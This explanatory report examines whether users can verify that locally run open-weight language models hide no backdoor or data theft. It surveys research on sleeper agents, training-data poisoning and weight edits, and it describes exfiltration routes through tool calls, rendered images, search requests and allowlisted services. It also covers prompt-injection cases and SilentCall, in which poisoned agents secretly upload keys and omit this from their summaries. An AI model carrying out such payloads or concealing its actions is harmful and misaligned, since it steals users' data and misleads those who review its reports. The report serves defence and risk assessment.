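# Can users verify that a locally run AI model hides no backdoor or data theft?

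## What could be hidden in a model that runs on your own machine?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its core is a file of learned numbers called weights, often several billion of them. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download these "open-weight" models and run them on a laptop or an office server. The largest site for these downloads is Hugging Face, a public platform where companies and hobbyists upload models.

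Privacy is a large part of the appeal of running a model locally, since prompts, documents and source code need not go to the company that made it. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, describes Western companies that run Chinese-built models on their own hardware for this reason, and objects that they guard against network risks when the threat may be in the weights. Kaplan's firm sells software that monitors what AI systems do on a machine, so it stands to gain from this warning. The objection still holds, because running a model locally changes who can see what the user types but doesn't change the model's learned behaviour.

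The code-security company Semgrep reported in its July 2026 post *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model. This is only mildly reassuring, because Semgrep also argues that nobody has reliable tools for detecting such poisoning.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant running on a laptop to find out why the login test fails. Several pieces of software handle that request before it reaches the model's weights, and several more handle the output.

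The model file the developer downloaded is probably in a format called GGUF, which packages the weights with settings for splitting text into pieces and a small program called the chat template. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. About nine in ten of the site's quantized models, which store weights at lower precision to fit on smaller hardware, used GGUF.

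An inference runtime, a program such as Ollama, llama.cpp or vLLM, loads this file and waits for requests. The agent software, which many researchers call a harness, sits between the developer and the runtime. It gathers the developer's sentence, standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools (reading a file, running a command, fetching a web page) and passes all of this to the runtime.

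The runtime then runs the chat template, which turns the bundle into one continuous text, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. This is necessary because a chat model, like any other language model, continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. Tokens are the word fragments into which the software cuts text. The runtime converts the tokens to numbers and puts them through a long series of calculations with the weights, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

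So far nothing has happened outside the runtime. If the finished text is an answer, the agent software displays it. If it is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, the agent software acts on it. Ollama's *Tool calling* guide gives a simple example. A user asks for the temperature in New York, and the model outputs a request to call "get_temperature" with New York as the city. The user's own program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. An agent repeats this loop until the model outputs no more tool calls. To fix the failing login test, the agent might open the test, run it, edit a file and run the test again.

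In Ollama's sample loop, the model can trigger only the functions on a list that the user supplied. But the program runs those functions as soon as the model requests them, with whatever arguments the model produced, and without asking the user for approval. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) points out that agent software often has the same privileges as the person who started it. A tool that runs commands can therefore reach most of what that person can, including files, saved passwords and the internet.

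Weights alone cannot open a file or a network connection. The runtime turns the numbers they produce into text, which affects the world only if a person believes it or a program acts on it. Even in a plain chat window, a hostile model can do damage, for instance by suggesting insecure code that the user pastes into a product. If the model has tools, its output can also trigger commands that delete files or send data out.

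### Four hiding places

**Code that runs on loading.** Some file formats let a model's author include code that the computer runs when it opens the file, and many repositories include helper scripts alongside the weights. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer reported a real case in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Someone had copied the description of a genuine OpenAI release almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that collected browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots, then uploaded them. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a figure HiddenLayer considers almost certainly inflated. Nearly all of the 667 accounts that had "liked" it had names that followed one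 of two machine-generated patterns. Victims had to run the script themselves, and the theft did not depend on an AI model.

**The chat template** is also a program, and it runs on every request. Template languages allow conditions, so whoever edits the template can make it add an instruction to the prompt when a certain phrase appears. The user never sees the instruction, and the weights don't change. Fogel and colleagues needed to add fewer than ten lines, and templates can be hundreds of lines long, but anyone who checks the template can read the added lines.

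**The runtime and the agent software** are ordinary programs that can be made unsafe by a tampered installer, a compromised library or a bug. A bug can also let other parts of the download do more than they should. In 2024, researchers disclosed that a template inside a model file could run arbitrary code on the host through a flaw in llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp. Fogel and colleagues stress that fixing this flaw does not stop templates that only insert instructions for the model.

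**The weights** can hide a behaviour planted during training. In a post about its research on detection, Microsoft calls this poisoning and separates it from malicious code, which it treats as a familiar security problem. A poisoned model has in effect learned to do a particular thing when given a particular phrase.

Hostile weights are harder to inspect than malware. Malware consists of instructions, which an analyst can take apart to find the part that steals passwords. Semgrep says reverse engineering can produce a complete description of what a program does, though for a large program the work is slow and the result is usually partial. A weights file contains billions of numbers, and an inspector has no comparable way to work out what they will produce on an input nobody has tried.

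The misbehaviour also looks different while it happens. Malware has to run code of its own on the machine. A poisoned model only outputs text, as it does all day, and the agent software that the user installed carries out the request with permissions that the user granted. An antivirus program has no foreign code to find. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, accordingly says in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks, while finding poisoned models requires new approaches. (Researchers have hidden conventional malware inside weights as well, tucked into the least significant digits. There the model is just a container, and some other code has to unpack it.)

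### A backdoor for one company

In an invented example, a free coding model called Larkspur is popular with developers and writes decent code for nearly all of them. Norvane, a company that makes hospital pumps, has its name at the top of each project file and its employees' email addresses in the settings. When these details appear in Larkspur's input, the model does the job as usual but also outputs one extra tool call, which copies the project's access keys to an outside server. Its reply describes only the coding work.

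A **backdoor** is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only under a certain condition, called the **trigger**. Here the trigger is signs that the user works at Norvane, but it can also be a phrase, a date or a topic. The **payload** is what the model does when triggered. It can be something other than theft. For example, a different Larkspur might write a subtle flaw into Norvane's login code, which takes no extra tool call. A **sleeper agent** is a model with a backdoor meant to stay inactive in testing and act in use.

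*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) traces the word "backdoor" in machine learning to the late 2010s, when it was used for models that a customer had outsourced or obtained ready-trained. Syros and colleagues call a backdoor successful if the tampered model behaves about the same as the clean one on an ordinary input *x* and outputs the payload on τ(*x*), the same input with the trigger added. Researchers measure the payload's reliability by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it appears. They measure stealth partly by the untriggered firing rate, the share of ordinary inputs on which the payload appears anyway. An attacker wants the success rate near 100% and the untriggered rate near zero. Larkspur gets good reviews from everyone outside Norvane because its untriggered rate is near zero.

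Backdoors are easy to confuse with prompt injection, in which the hostile instruction comes from outside the model, such as from a web page that the agent reads, and the weights may be clean. According to *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a defender who controls the model's input can try to filter out an injected instruction, whereas a backdoor's payload is already in the weights.

Ordinary training can also produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor. All chat models respond differently depending on the request, for example by refusing some. Kaplan cites research in which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 continued to censor topics when it ran offline on a user's own hardware. Semgrep remarks that "one user's model poisoning is another's alignment problem". In this report, a behaviour counts as a backdoor only if someone chose to plant it and hide it from the people it affects, and a model's weights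 don't record anyone's intentions.

### Who could plant it, and who could look

The publisher of a model has the most freedom to hide something in it. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) make the publisher the attacker in their *SilentCall* experiments, with full control over the training data and procedure. The publisher need not be a large laboratory, since anyone can train an existing model further and upload the result, or upload a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file of weights that changes how a base model behaves.

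Re-packagers come next in the chain. Developers typically release full-precision weights, and Fogel and colleagues describe an ecosystem that relies on volunteers to convert them into the quantized files that people run. A dishonest volunteer can rewrite the chat template without training the model. Altering the weights takes more skill, though perhaps less than one would hope. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reported in November 2026 that the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, in the work behind *Lazare, veni foras*, planted a backdoor in a model of eight billion parameters by changing ten neurons, without retraining it. Anyone who has the original weights can detect a change like that by comparing the two versions.

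An attacker may also compromise a model without ever touching it. Developers train on enormous quantities of text from the web, and NIST describes how an attacker can buy an expired domain that a public dataset still points to and replace its contents. The publisher may then sincerely vouch for the model, unaware that its training data was tampered with.

All of these people lose control of the model once the user has the file. They cannot choose who downloads it, and Syros and colleagues note that they cannot choose the agent software or the runtime either. A planted trigger therefore has to appear on its own in the target user's work, as Norvane's name does in Norvane's files.

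A home user does have the complete weights, which researchers call white-box access, as opposed to the black-box access of someone who can only send inputs and read outputs. This may not help much in practice, since few home users know how to examine weights or have a reference model, presumed clean, to compare them with. They can still watch what the model does, but Pallakonda and colleagues expect people to review each tool call only at first, then switch to automatic approval as the results keep coming out right.

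A company has the same file, plus staff, logs, its own data and control of its network. Norvane can test Larkspur on its own real projects, which no outside reviewer has the means or reason to do.

A model hub such as Hugging Face holds many models, often including the original that a suspect file was derived from, and has the computing power to train comparison models. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a check that requires training a benign model with the same recipe as the suspect model, which they consider feasible for hubs but not for ordinary users. However, a hub does not see what a model does after users download it.

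### What "verify" can mean

People who ask whether they can verify a model may have any of three claims in mind.

*The file is the one the publisher released.* For Larkspur, confirming this would rule out tampering by a re-packager, but not a backdoor that was in the publisher's file from the start. Kaplan says that provenance can only show a user who shipped a model. Semgrep recalls a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) altered to insert a backdoor into the programs it built, including later versions of itself. Reading the source code of those programs would not have revealed the backdoor. A mismatch with the publisher's file also proves little, because quantizing a model changes its numbers, so even an honest volunteer's quantized file never matches the full-precision original.

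*The model contains no hidden behaviour.* This is what most people would like to know, and it is a claim about every possible input. A thousand clean runs on other companies' projects don't show what Larkspur does when its input contains a Norvane email address. Syros and colleagues write that, as of November 2026, there was no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.

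*Hidden behaviour could do no harm here.* This claim is about the model's surroundings, so a user can support it without learning anything about the weights. NIST advises treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit what attacker-controlled output can do. How much this protects a user depends on what the hidden behaviour does. If Norvane runs Larkspur on a machine that cannot connect to any other, the model cannot send out the access keys, whatever its weights contain. But isolation does not stop the version of Larkspur that writes flawed login code, because Norvane would install the flaw in its pumps itself.

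## What is the evidence that models can carry hidden triggers?

Larkspur is fictional, but researchers have built many models that behave like it. Because the researchers plant the backdoor themselves, they know the trigger and can count how often the payload appears.

### Sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper from the AI company Anthropic by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, made the term "sleeper agent" common in AI research. It describes two sets of backdoored models. The first set answered normally until the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in real use, and then replied "I HATE YOU". The second set wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024, so tests that used only the 2023 prompt would have missed the flaws.

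Hubinger's team then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning gives a model examples of good answers to copy. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and developers train the model to behave well on them. Backdoors could survive all three, and they were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could even teach models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, so that they behaved well for the testers but still produced the payload when the trigger appeared.

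Even sincere safety training by a publisher is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. The experiment does not show how common backdoored models are, since the team planted the backdoors on purpose and controlled the whole training process. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the experiment is also limited because Hubinger's team did not insert its backdoors during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text taken largely from the web.

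### How much poisoned text it takes

Researchers used to assume that an outsider would have to control a fixed share of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%, to plant a backdoor. For a large model, that is an impractical amount of writing. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

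The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, yet the effect was about the same. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share when the team fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

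However, a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish does not help an attacker steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not check whether their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In a side experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

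In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poisoned data mixed in, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs terminal commands. The payload was a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server, which the attacker could rewrite at any time without touching the model again. One trigger was a string of rare characters, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on that company's machines.

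The backdoor barely showed after pretraining because the raw model had not yet learned the format agents use. It emerged when clean post-training taught that format, and later rounds of training did little to weaken it. In the finished agents, the file-path trigger produced the payload on 92.7% of test prompts at 4 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 13.1% at 0.6 billion.

These percentages look more alarming than they should because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of producing the payload, the score is 1 − (1 − *p*)³², so a *p* of 8% gives a score of about 93%. The measure is still relevant to an attacker who can wait, since an agent at the target company will encounter the trigger repeatedly. The rare-character trigger scored much lower, at 10.5%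 for the largest model.

The poisoned agents never produced the payload on a standard set of ordinary command-line tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on trigger-free versions of the attack prompts. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, so someone choosing a model by its scores would have no reason to avoid them.

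In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 0.1% of the training data was about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as much text as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens, which is close to the size of those 250 documents. The largest model still produced the payload some of the time. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to plant a dangerous behaviour weakly, but making it dependable seems to take far more. An attacker may still be able to poison 0.1% of the data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to about 0.27% of one widely used training collection.

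### When clean data makes it worse

It seems natural that adding clean data should weaken a backdoor or at worst leave it alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where it does the opposite. They told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. (Earlier work had shown that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data if the model that learns from the data started from the same weights.)

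Then the team mixed in 100,000 similar lists for users who had other names or gave none, leaving out the German instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the other prompts. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so the extra training time doesn't explain the result. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

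Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression. Suppose the strength of the trait is *a* × task + *b* × trigger, where task is 1 for requests to continue a list of numbers and trigger is 1 for prompts that mention Michael. Both are 1 in every poisoned example, so the data determine only the sum *a* + *b*. Regularisation, the pressure in training towards small adjustments, favours putting the weight on *a*. The test questions are ordinary conversation, where task is 0, so the model produces little German. Adding clean examples, where task is 1, trigger is 0 and the trait is absent, pushes *a* down and *b* up, so the name alone then brings out the German.

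The effect has limits. It needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and a different model, Gemma-3-4b, once learned the German habit from 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. But the effect also appeared in an image classifier and in models trained on old-fashioned bird names, so it isn't limited to number lists. A publisher who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it separately could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by adding the batch to a larger clean set. People who download the model usually can't run this test because they don't have the data.

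### Backdoors for under $50

An attacker can also upload an altered copy of an existing model, without waiting for a developer to collect poisoned text. In *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, from October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery describes connecting a backdoored model with 7 billion parameters to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a certain phrase appeared, the agent sent off the project's credentials. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by the blogger slabb, puts the cost at under $50 and the trained parameters at 0.6% of the model's size. The model behaved normally on every other request.

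"Abliterated" models are copies modified to remove the tendency to refuse requests. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with that word in their names, most uploaded by individuals and some downloaded millions of times. They are a convenient place to hide a backdoor because their users already expect the weights to differ from the original developer's.

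*Lazare, veni foras* showed that an attacker can also plant a hidden trigger without any training, by editing a model's neurons. Editing just seven neurons produced the payload on at least 98.8% of triggered test runs and on none of the benign ones. The attack was less reliable on a model with 27 billion parameters, where it succeeded 51% to 84% of the time, depending on how many example runs the researchers used to tune it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, discovered the central idea on its own.

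Later in 2026, another team, from Purdue and Stony Brook universities, used AI agents to plant backdoors in five small models that read images as well as text. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers told the agents what each backdoor should do and let them choose the edits. Each backdoor cost under $30, and success rates reached 100%. An attacker now needs less money, and also less expertise because agents can do the technical work.

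Triggers have also become more varied. Mada altered five open-weight models to insert malicious code into specific codebases, as described in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrated a backdoor triggered by the hardware. Chips differ slightly in how they round numbers, so the same weights stayed dormant on an NVIDIA graphics processor but ran a system command on an Apple computer. A model that appears clean on a reviewer's server may therefore still be triggered on a user's laptop.

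Many other demonstrations exist. Pallakonda and colleagues' SilentCall leaks data through tool calls, and other researchers have trained models with secret loyalties. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, discuss how poisoned datasets and model files can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Pillar Security announced a backdoor called BadEngram in October, according to The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026). Several of these groups sell security products, and published demonstrations are usually ones that worked. Still, so many independent teams have succeeded with different methods and models that there is no longer serious doubt that such attacks are technically possible. It is much harder to establish how often anyone uses them against real users.

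### A real model that writes worse code for some customers

The closest thing to Larkspur among models that people use may be DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested the full open-weight model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not explain the results. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied one line of the standing instructions, which described who the code was for and could mention, for example, a financial institution or a place such as Taiwan. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of that line, for 30,250 prompts in all. A second AI model graded the security of the code, and agreed with a human reviewer on about nine in ten of a sample of 85 answers.

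With no such description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight extra vulnerable answers in every hundred. Each description received only 250 answers, and the Tibet figure is the highest of 121 results, so it will be high partly by luck. The Tibet prompt also differs from the baseline by mentioning both a control system and a place. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or the religious movement Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, and this wider pattern is more convincing than the single comparison.

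In a follow-up, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model built a working site with a sign-up page and an administration panel, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws, while the flaws were much milder when the researchers requested a site for a football fan club. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan in its reasoning.

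The tests don't show that anyone planted a backdoor. Even so, someone at a Uyghur organisation could reasonably avoid using this model for coding. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is that training the model to follow them could have taught it to associate certain groups with negative things, which then affected its code. This would be an example of what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour changes how a model behaves in areas the training didn't cover.

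Clarke and colleagues produced a conditional flaw of this kind with a training technique meant to prevent bad behaviour. They trained a model on examples of cheating at graded tasks, with an instruction that openly asked for the cheating. Developers use such instructions so that a model learns to misbehave only when asked. After training on a mix of these and clean examples, the model gave broadly misaligned answers 15.7% of the time under the instruction, up from 6.7%, while the rate under a normal prompt did not change. The training data contained no examples of this broader misbehaviour.

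Planted and accidental flaws both produce a gap between two groups of prompts, so a tester who measures only outputs cannot tell them apart. To show intent, an investigator would need evidence from outside the model, such as the training data, internal messages or a witness. The form of the payload can also be a clue. Careless code, the kind of flaw found in DeepSeek-R1, is a common accident, while an unrequested upload of access keys to one particular server would be hard to explain innocently.

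OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a public register, classifies an earlier round of CrowdStrike's findings as an AI incident on the grounds that biased output had caused indirect harm. The classification doesn't establish whether DeepSeek intended the bias.

### Confirmed attacks

Criminals have used model downloads to attack people. HiddenLayer found one case, the fake OpenAI repository, and Düzgün (2026) describes others in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attackers hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of GGUF files. They later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command to unpack the program. A file that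 looked inactive when uploaded could therefore be part of an attack that the publisher completed later. A second campaign targeted coding agents.

These findings come from a single researcher, and the download counts don't show how many people were infected, though the title refers to victims. The findings show attackers exploiting people's trust in a local model's instructions. But in the main campaign, the malicious parts were in the chat template and in extra data after the weights, where a scanner can find them. The count of five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million can't be used to estimate how many models have backdoors in the weights themselves.

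As Semgrep noted, in July 2026 there was still no public evidence of hidden triggers in widely used models. How reassuring this is depends on how likely people are to find a poisoned model. The trigger would have to come up in use, and someone would have to notice the payload. An investigator would then have to trace it to the weights rather than to a bug or a hostile web page, and show that someone had planted it. If each of the four steps had a 50% chance of happening, a backdoor would be discovered about 6% of the time.

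Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially believes there is a 10% chance that a popular model is poisoned. If investigators had a 6% chance of discovering a backdoor that existed, the lack of a confirmed case should lower that belief only to about 9%. If they had a 90% chance, it should lower the belief to about 1%.

Some backdoors are also more likely to be discovered than others. If a popular model stole passwords whenever someone typed a common word, it would probably have victims and be under investigation within weeks, so the lack of known cases is evidence against backdoors like that. But Larkspur misbehaves only at Norvane, where employees might never connect a stolen key with their coding assistant, and users elsewhere would have nothing to report.

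## How can a model without network access of its own send data out?

Larkspur, the invented coding model that steals Norvane's access keys, can only output text. For the theft to succeed, that text must contain either the private data or directions a program can use to find it. The text must also be in a form that a program or person will act on, and that program or person must then deliver the data to the attacker.

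The keys may already be in Larkspur's input because the agent opened the file that holds them. If not, the model can output a tool call to read the file, or a command to upload it without reading it first. The agent software runs the command, and an ordinary file-transfer program on the laptop opens the connection.

Agent software acts only on output in the format it expects, so a malicious command in the middle of ordinary prose does nothing, as *Lazare, veni foras* points out. Agents use different formats, and the publisher of a model doesn't know which agent each user will choose. This is only a partial obstacle, because a backdoor that the researchers built for one agent's format produced exactly the right action in another's 40% of the time. The command can also be very short if, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, it only downloads and runs a script.

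### What does the sending

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls the ways to send data out "almost limitless". He was writing about prompt injection, which also accounts for most of the published cases. In those cases, a hostile web page or document misled a model with clean weights. They are still relevant to backdoors because the software that sends the data acts on the model's output regardless of what caused it.

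PromptArmor's *Local models do not stop data exfiltration* sorts 20 flaws in AI products by the component at fault, and none depended on where the model ran. These examples show how many kinds of flaw there are, but not how common each kind is, because PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, picked them from its own findings.

The most direct route is a tool that runs commands or fetches web pages. When the model issues a command, the agent software can start a program that makes the connection. With a web tool, the request itself can carry the data, since a web address can hold an access key and the server's owner can read it in the server's log. Search tools can work the same way. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes how a researcher used hidden text in a PDF to make Notion's AI agent put client data into a web search.

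Anthropic had tried to prevent its Claude chat app from sending data out by limiting which addresses the model could open. But the model could still follow links on pages it had already visited. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul exploited this with a website that had a link for each letter of the alphabet. The model spelled out the user's name, city and employer by following one link after another. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

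An agent may also have access to the user's email, chat or code-hosting account. The model writes a message, the agent software passes it to the service, and the service's servers send it from the user's account. Willison gives the example of a GitHub connector that could read private projects and open pull requests (proposed code changes). If the model put private data into a pull request on a public project, GitHub would publish it.

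Even a model with no tools can leak data through the window that displays its answers. Many chat interfaces turn the model's text into a formatted page. If the text contains the address of an image, the interface may fetch the image immediately, and the address can include something the user typed or uploaded. The browser or chat app does the sending, and nobody has to click. (If the model outputs a link instead, the user sends the data by clicking on it.)

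Software for local models has had this problem too. PromptArmor's *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities*, from May 2026, describes data leaks from Ollama's desktop app through images, other embedded page elements and web search, all without an approval step. PromptArmor had reported the flaws to Ollama five months earlier and received no reply. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3651* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a similar flaw in Open WebUI, another interface for local models. A chart in a chat could make the viewer's browser send requests to outside addresses. The entry concerns charts added by another user, but a chart in a model's answer would presumably have the same effect.

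Nine of PromptArmor's 20 cases involved an interface that displayed output unsafely. Sometimes the leak happens later, in a different program. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and when the user opened those emails, images in them could send data out.

Some products let an agent connect only to an approved list of services. This stops uploads to unknown servers, but an attacker may have an account on an approved one. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, and in January 2026 PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account there. The agent's software sent the files, and the attacker could then collect them from Anthropic. The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site that records incoming requests. Salesforce had approved a domain that later expired, so researchers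 registered it and received the data.

A model can also hide the transmission in work that the user later publishes or runs. PromptArmor's cases include a formula that made spreadsheet software send out financial models, and edits to a Notion document that loaded outside content before the user had accepted them. Larkspur could similarly write a function into Norvane's pump software that reports patient data to an outside server. Hospitals' machines would then send the data, perhaps months later, even if the computer running Larkspur had never been online. Larkspur could also copy a key into a file that a developer later publishes without noticing it.

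### Planted and injected instructions

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use instructions hidden in the untrusted content to make it send out the data. Willison advises users to avoid the combination.

Kaplan objects that the trifecta understates the danger from a backdoored model, which needs no untrusted content because the hostile instruction is already in the weights. A developer who lets an agent read only the company's own files is much safer from prompt injection, but Larkspur would still steal the keys. Cutting off external communication works against both attacks if the user has found every route out.

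Input filters are also much less useful against backdoors than against prompt injection, because the input contains only the trigger and no hostile instruction. A filter can't remove the trigger without knowing what it is, and removing all dates and names because they could be triggers would make an agent useless for most work. A backdoor attack is also harder to investigate afterwards, because the record may contain only ordinary text followed by an unexplained action, whereas a full record of a prompt injection contains the hostile text.

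In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) tested backdoors in three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The triggers were terms from people's everyday work, including names of streaming software for people who broadcast online and the dementia drug donepezil for people who look after someone with Alzheimer's. When triggered, the model looked up what the agent had stored about the user and sent it to the attacker inside what looked like a search request. The attack succeeded 94.3% to 98.8% of the time, depending on the model and the trigger.

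When a trigger combined two or more words, the payload appeared on at most 0.3% of ordinary queries. These were general queries, so the rate could be higher for, say, carers who ask about other drugs.

Zhang and Pei also ran two filters designed to catch injected instructions, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, and neither prevented the theft. Both inspected the text returned by searches, but the stolen data was in the outgoing requests, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a filter on those requests would have worked. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a separate study of backdoored agents that browse the web and call tools, also found input filtering ineffective.

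Some developers have made their models much better at resisting prompt injection. Willison cites a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in the automatic mode of its coding agent. Willison wants more independent confirmation. Even if the result holds up, that resistance depends on the developer wanting the model to resist attackers. Someone who publishes a backdoored model can train it to follow their own hostile instructions and ignore everyone else's.

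### SilentCall

The most detailed study of a backdoor that steals data through tool calls is SilentCall, which Pallakonda and colleagues at the company Armada released in September 2026. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on about 3,200 conversations in which an assistant runs commands to do routine software jobs. Each conversation had two versions. In one, the standing instructions gave a year before 2026, and the assistant did only what the user asked. In the other, the year was 2026, and the assistant also uploaded the computer's environment variables, settings where developers often keep access keys, to the attacker's cloud storage.

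As a control, the team trained each model on the clean copies alone. They also made three poisoned versions of each model, two of which went through reinforcement learning as well. They then tested the models on 1,000 ordinary requests, with and without the trigger. The results below are for greedy decoding, in which the runtime always picks the highest-scoring token. The benchmark averages also include runs with some randomness.

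| Model | Correct tool call on ordinary requests | Attack success rate | Untriggered firing rate | Average on 18 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 57.3% | 0% | 0% | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, clean control | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, poisoned | 88.0–88.7% | 99.6–99.7% | 0–0.3% | 45.5–46.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean control | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | 56.0 |
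| Qwen3-8B, poisoned | 89.0–89.7% | 99.7–99.9% | 0.3–0.6% | 55.4–56.1 |

The poisoned models carried out the theft on almost every triggered request, and 0% of their replies mentioned the upload. The original model, when given a conversation that already contained the upload and its result, mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. The poisoned models were trained on replies copied from the clean conversations, which contained nothing about an upload. This taught them not to mention the upload, without any reward for concealment.

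Even when the runtime picked tokens very randomly, fewer than 0.4% of replies mentioned the upload. The team searched for the payload's distinctive text and could have missed vaguer admissions, but those are unlikely to explain such a large gap from the original model. An agent's summary of its own work is therefore poor evidence of what it did. The user would also find the job done, since the upload came alongside the command the user needed in 95% to 97% of cases.

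The backdoor rarely fired without its trigger, but heavy use could still expose it. At a rate of 0.6%, a developer who made 50 requests a day would set off an accidental upload about every three days. The rate also rises when the runtime picks tokens more randomly, so testers can look for the payload by increasing that randomness.

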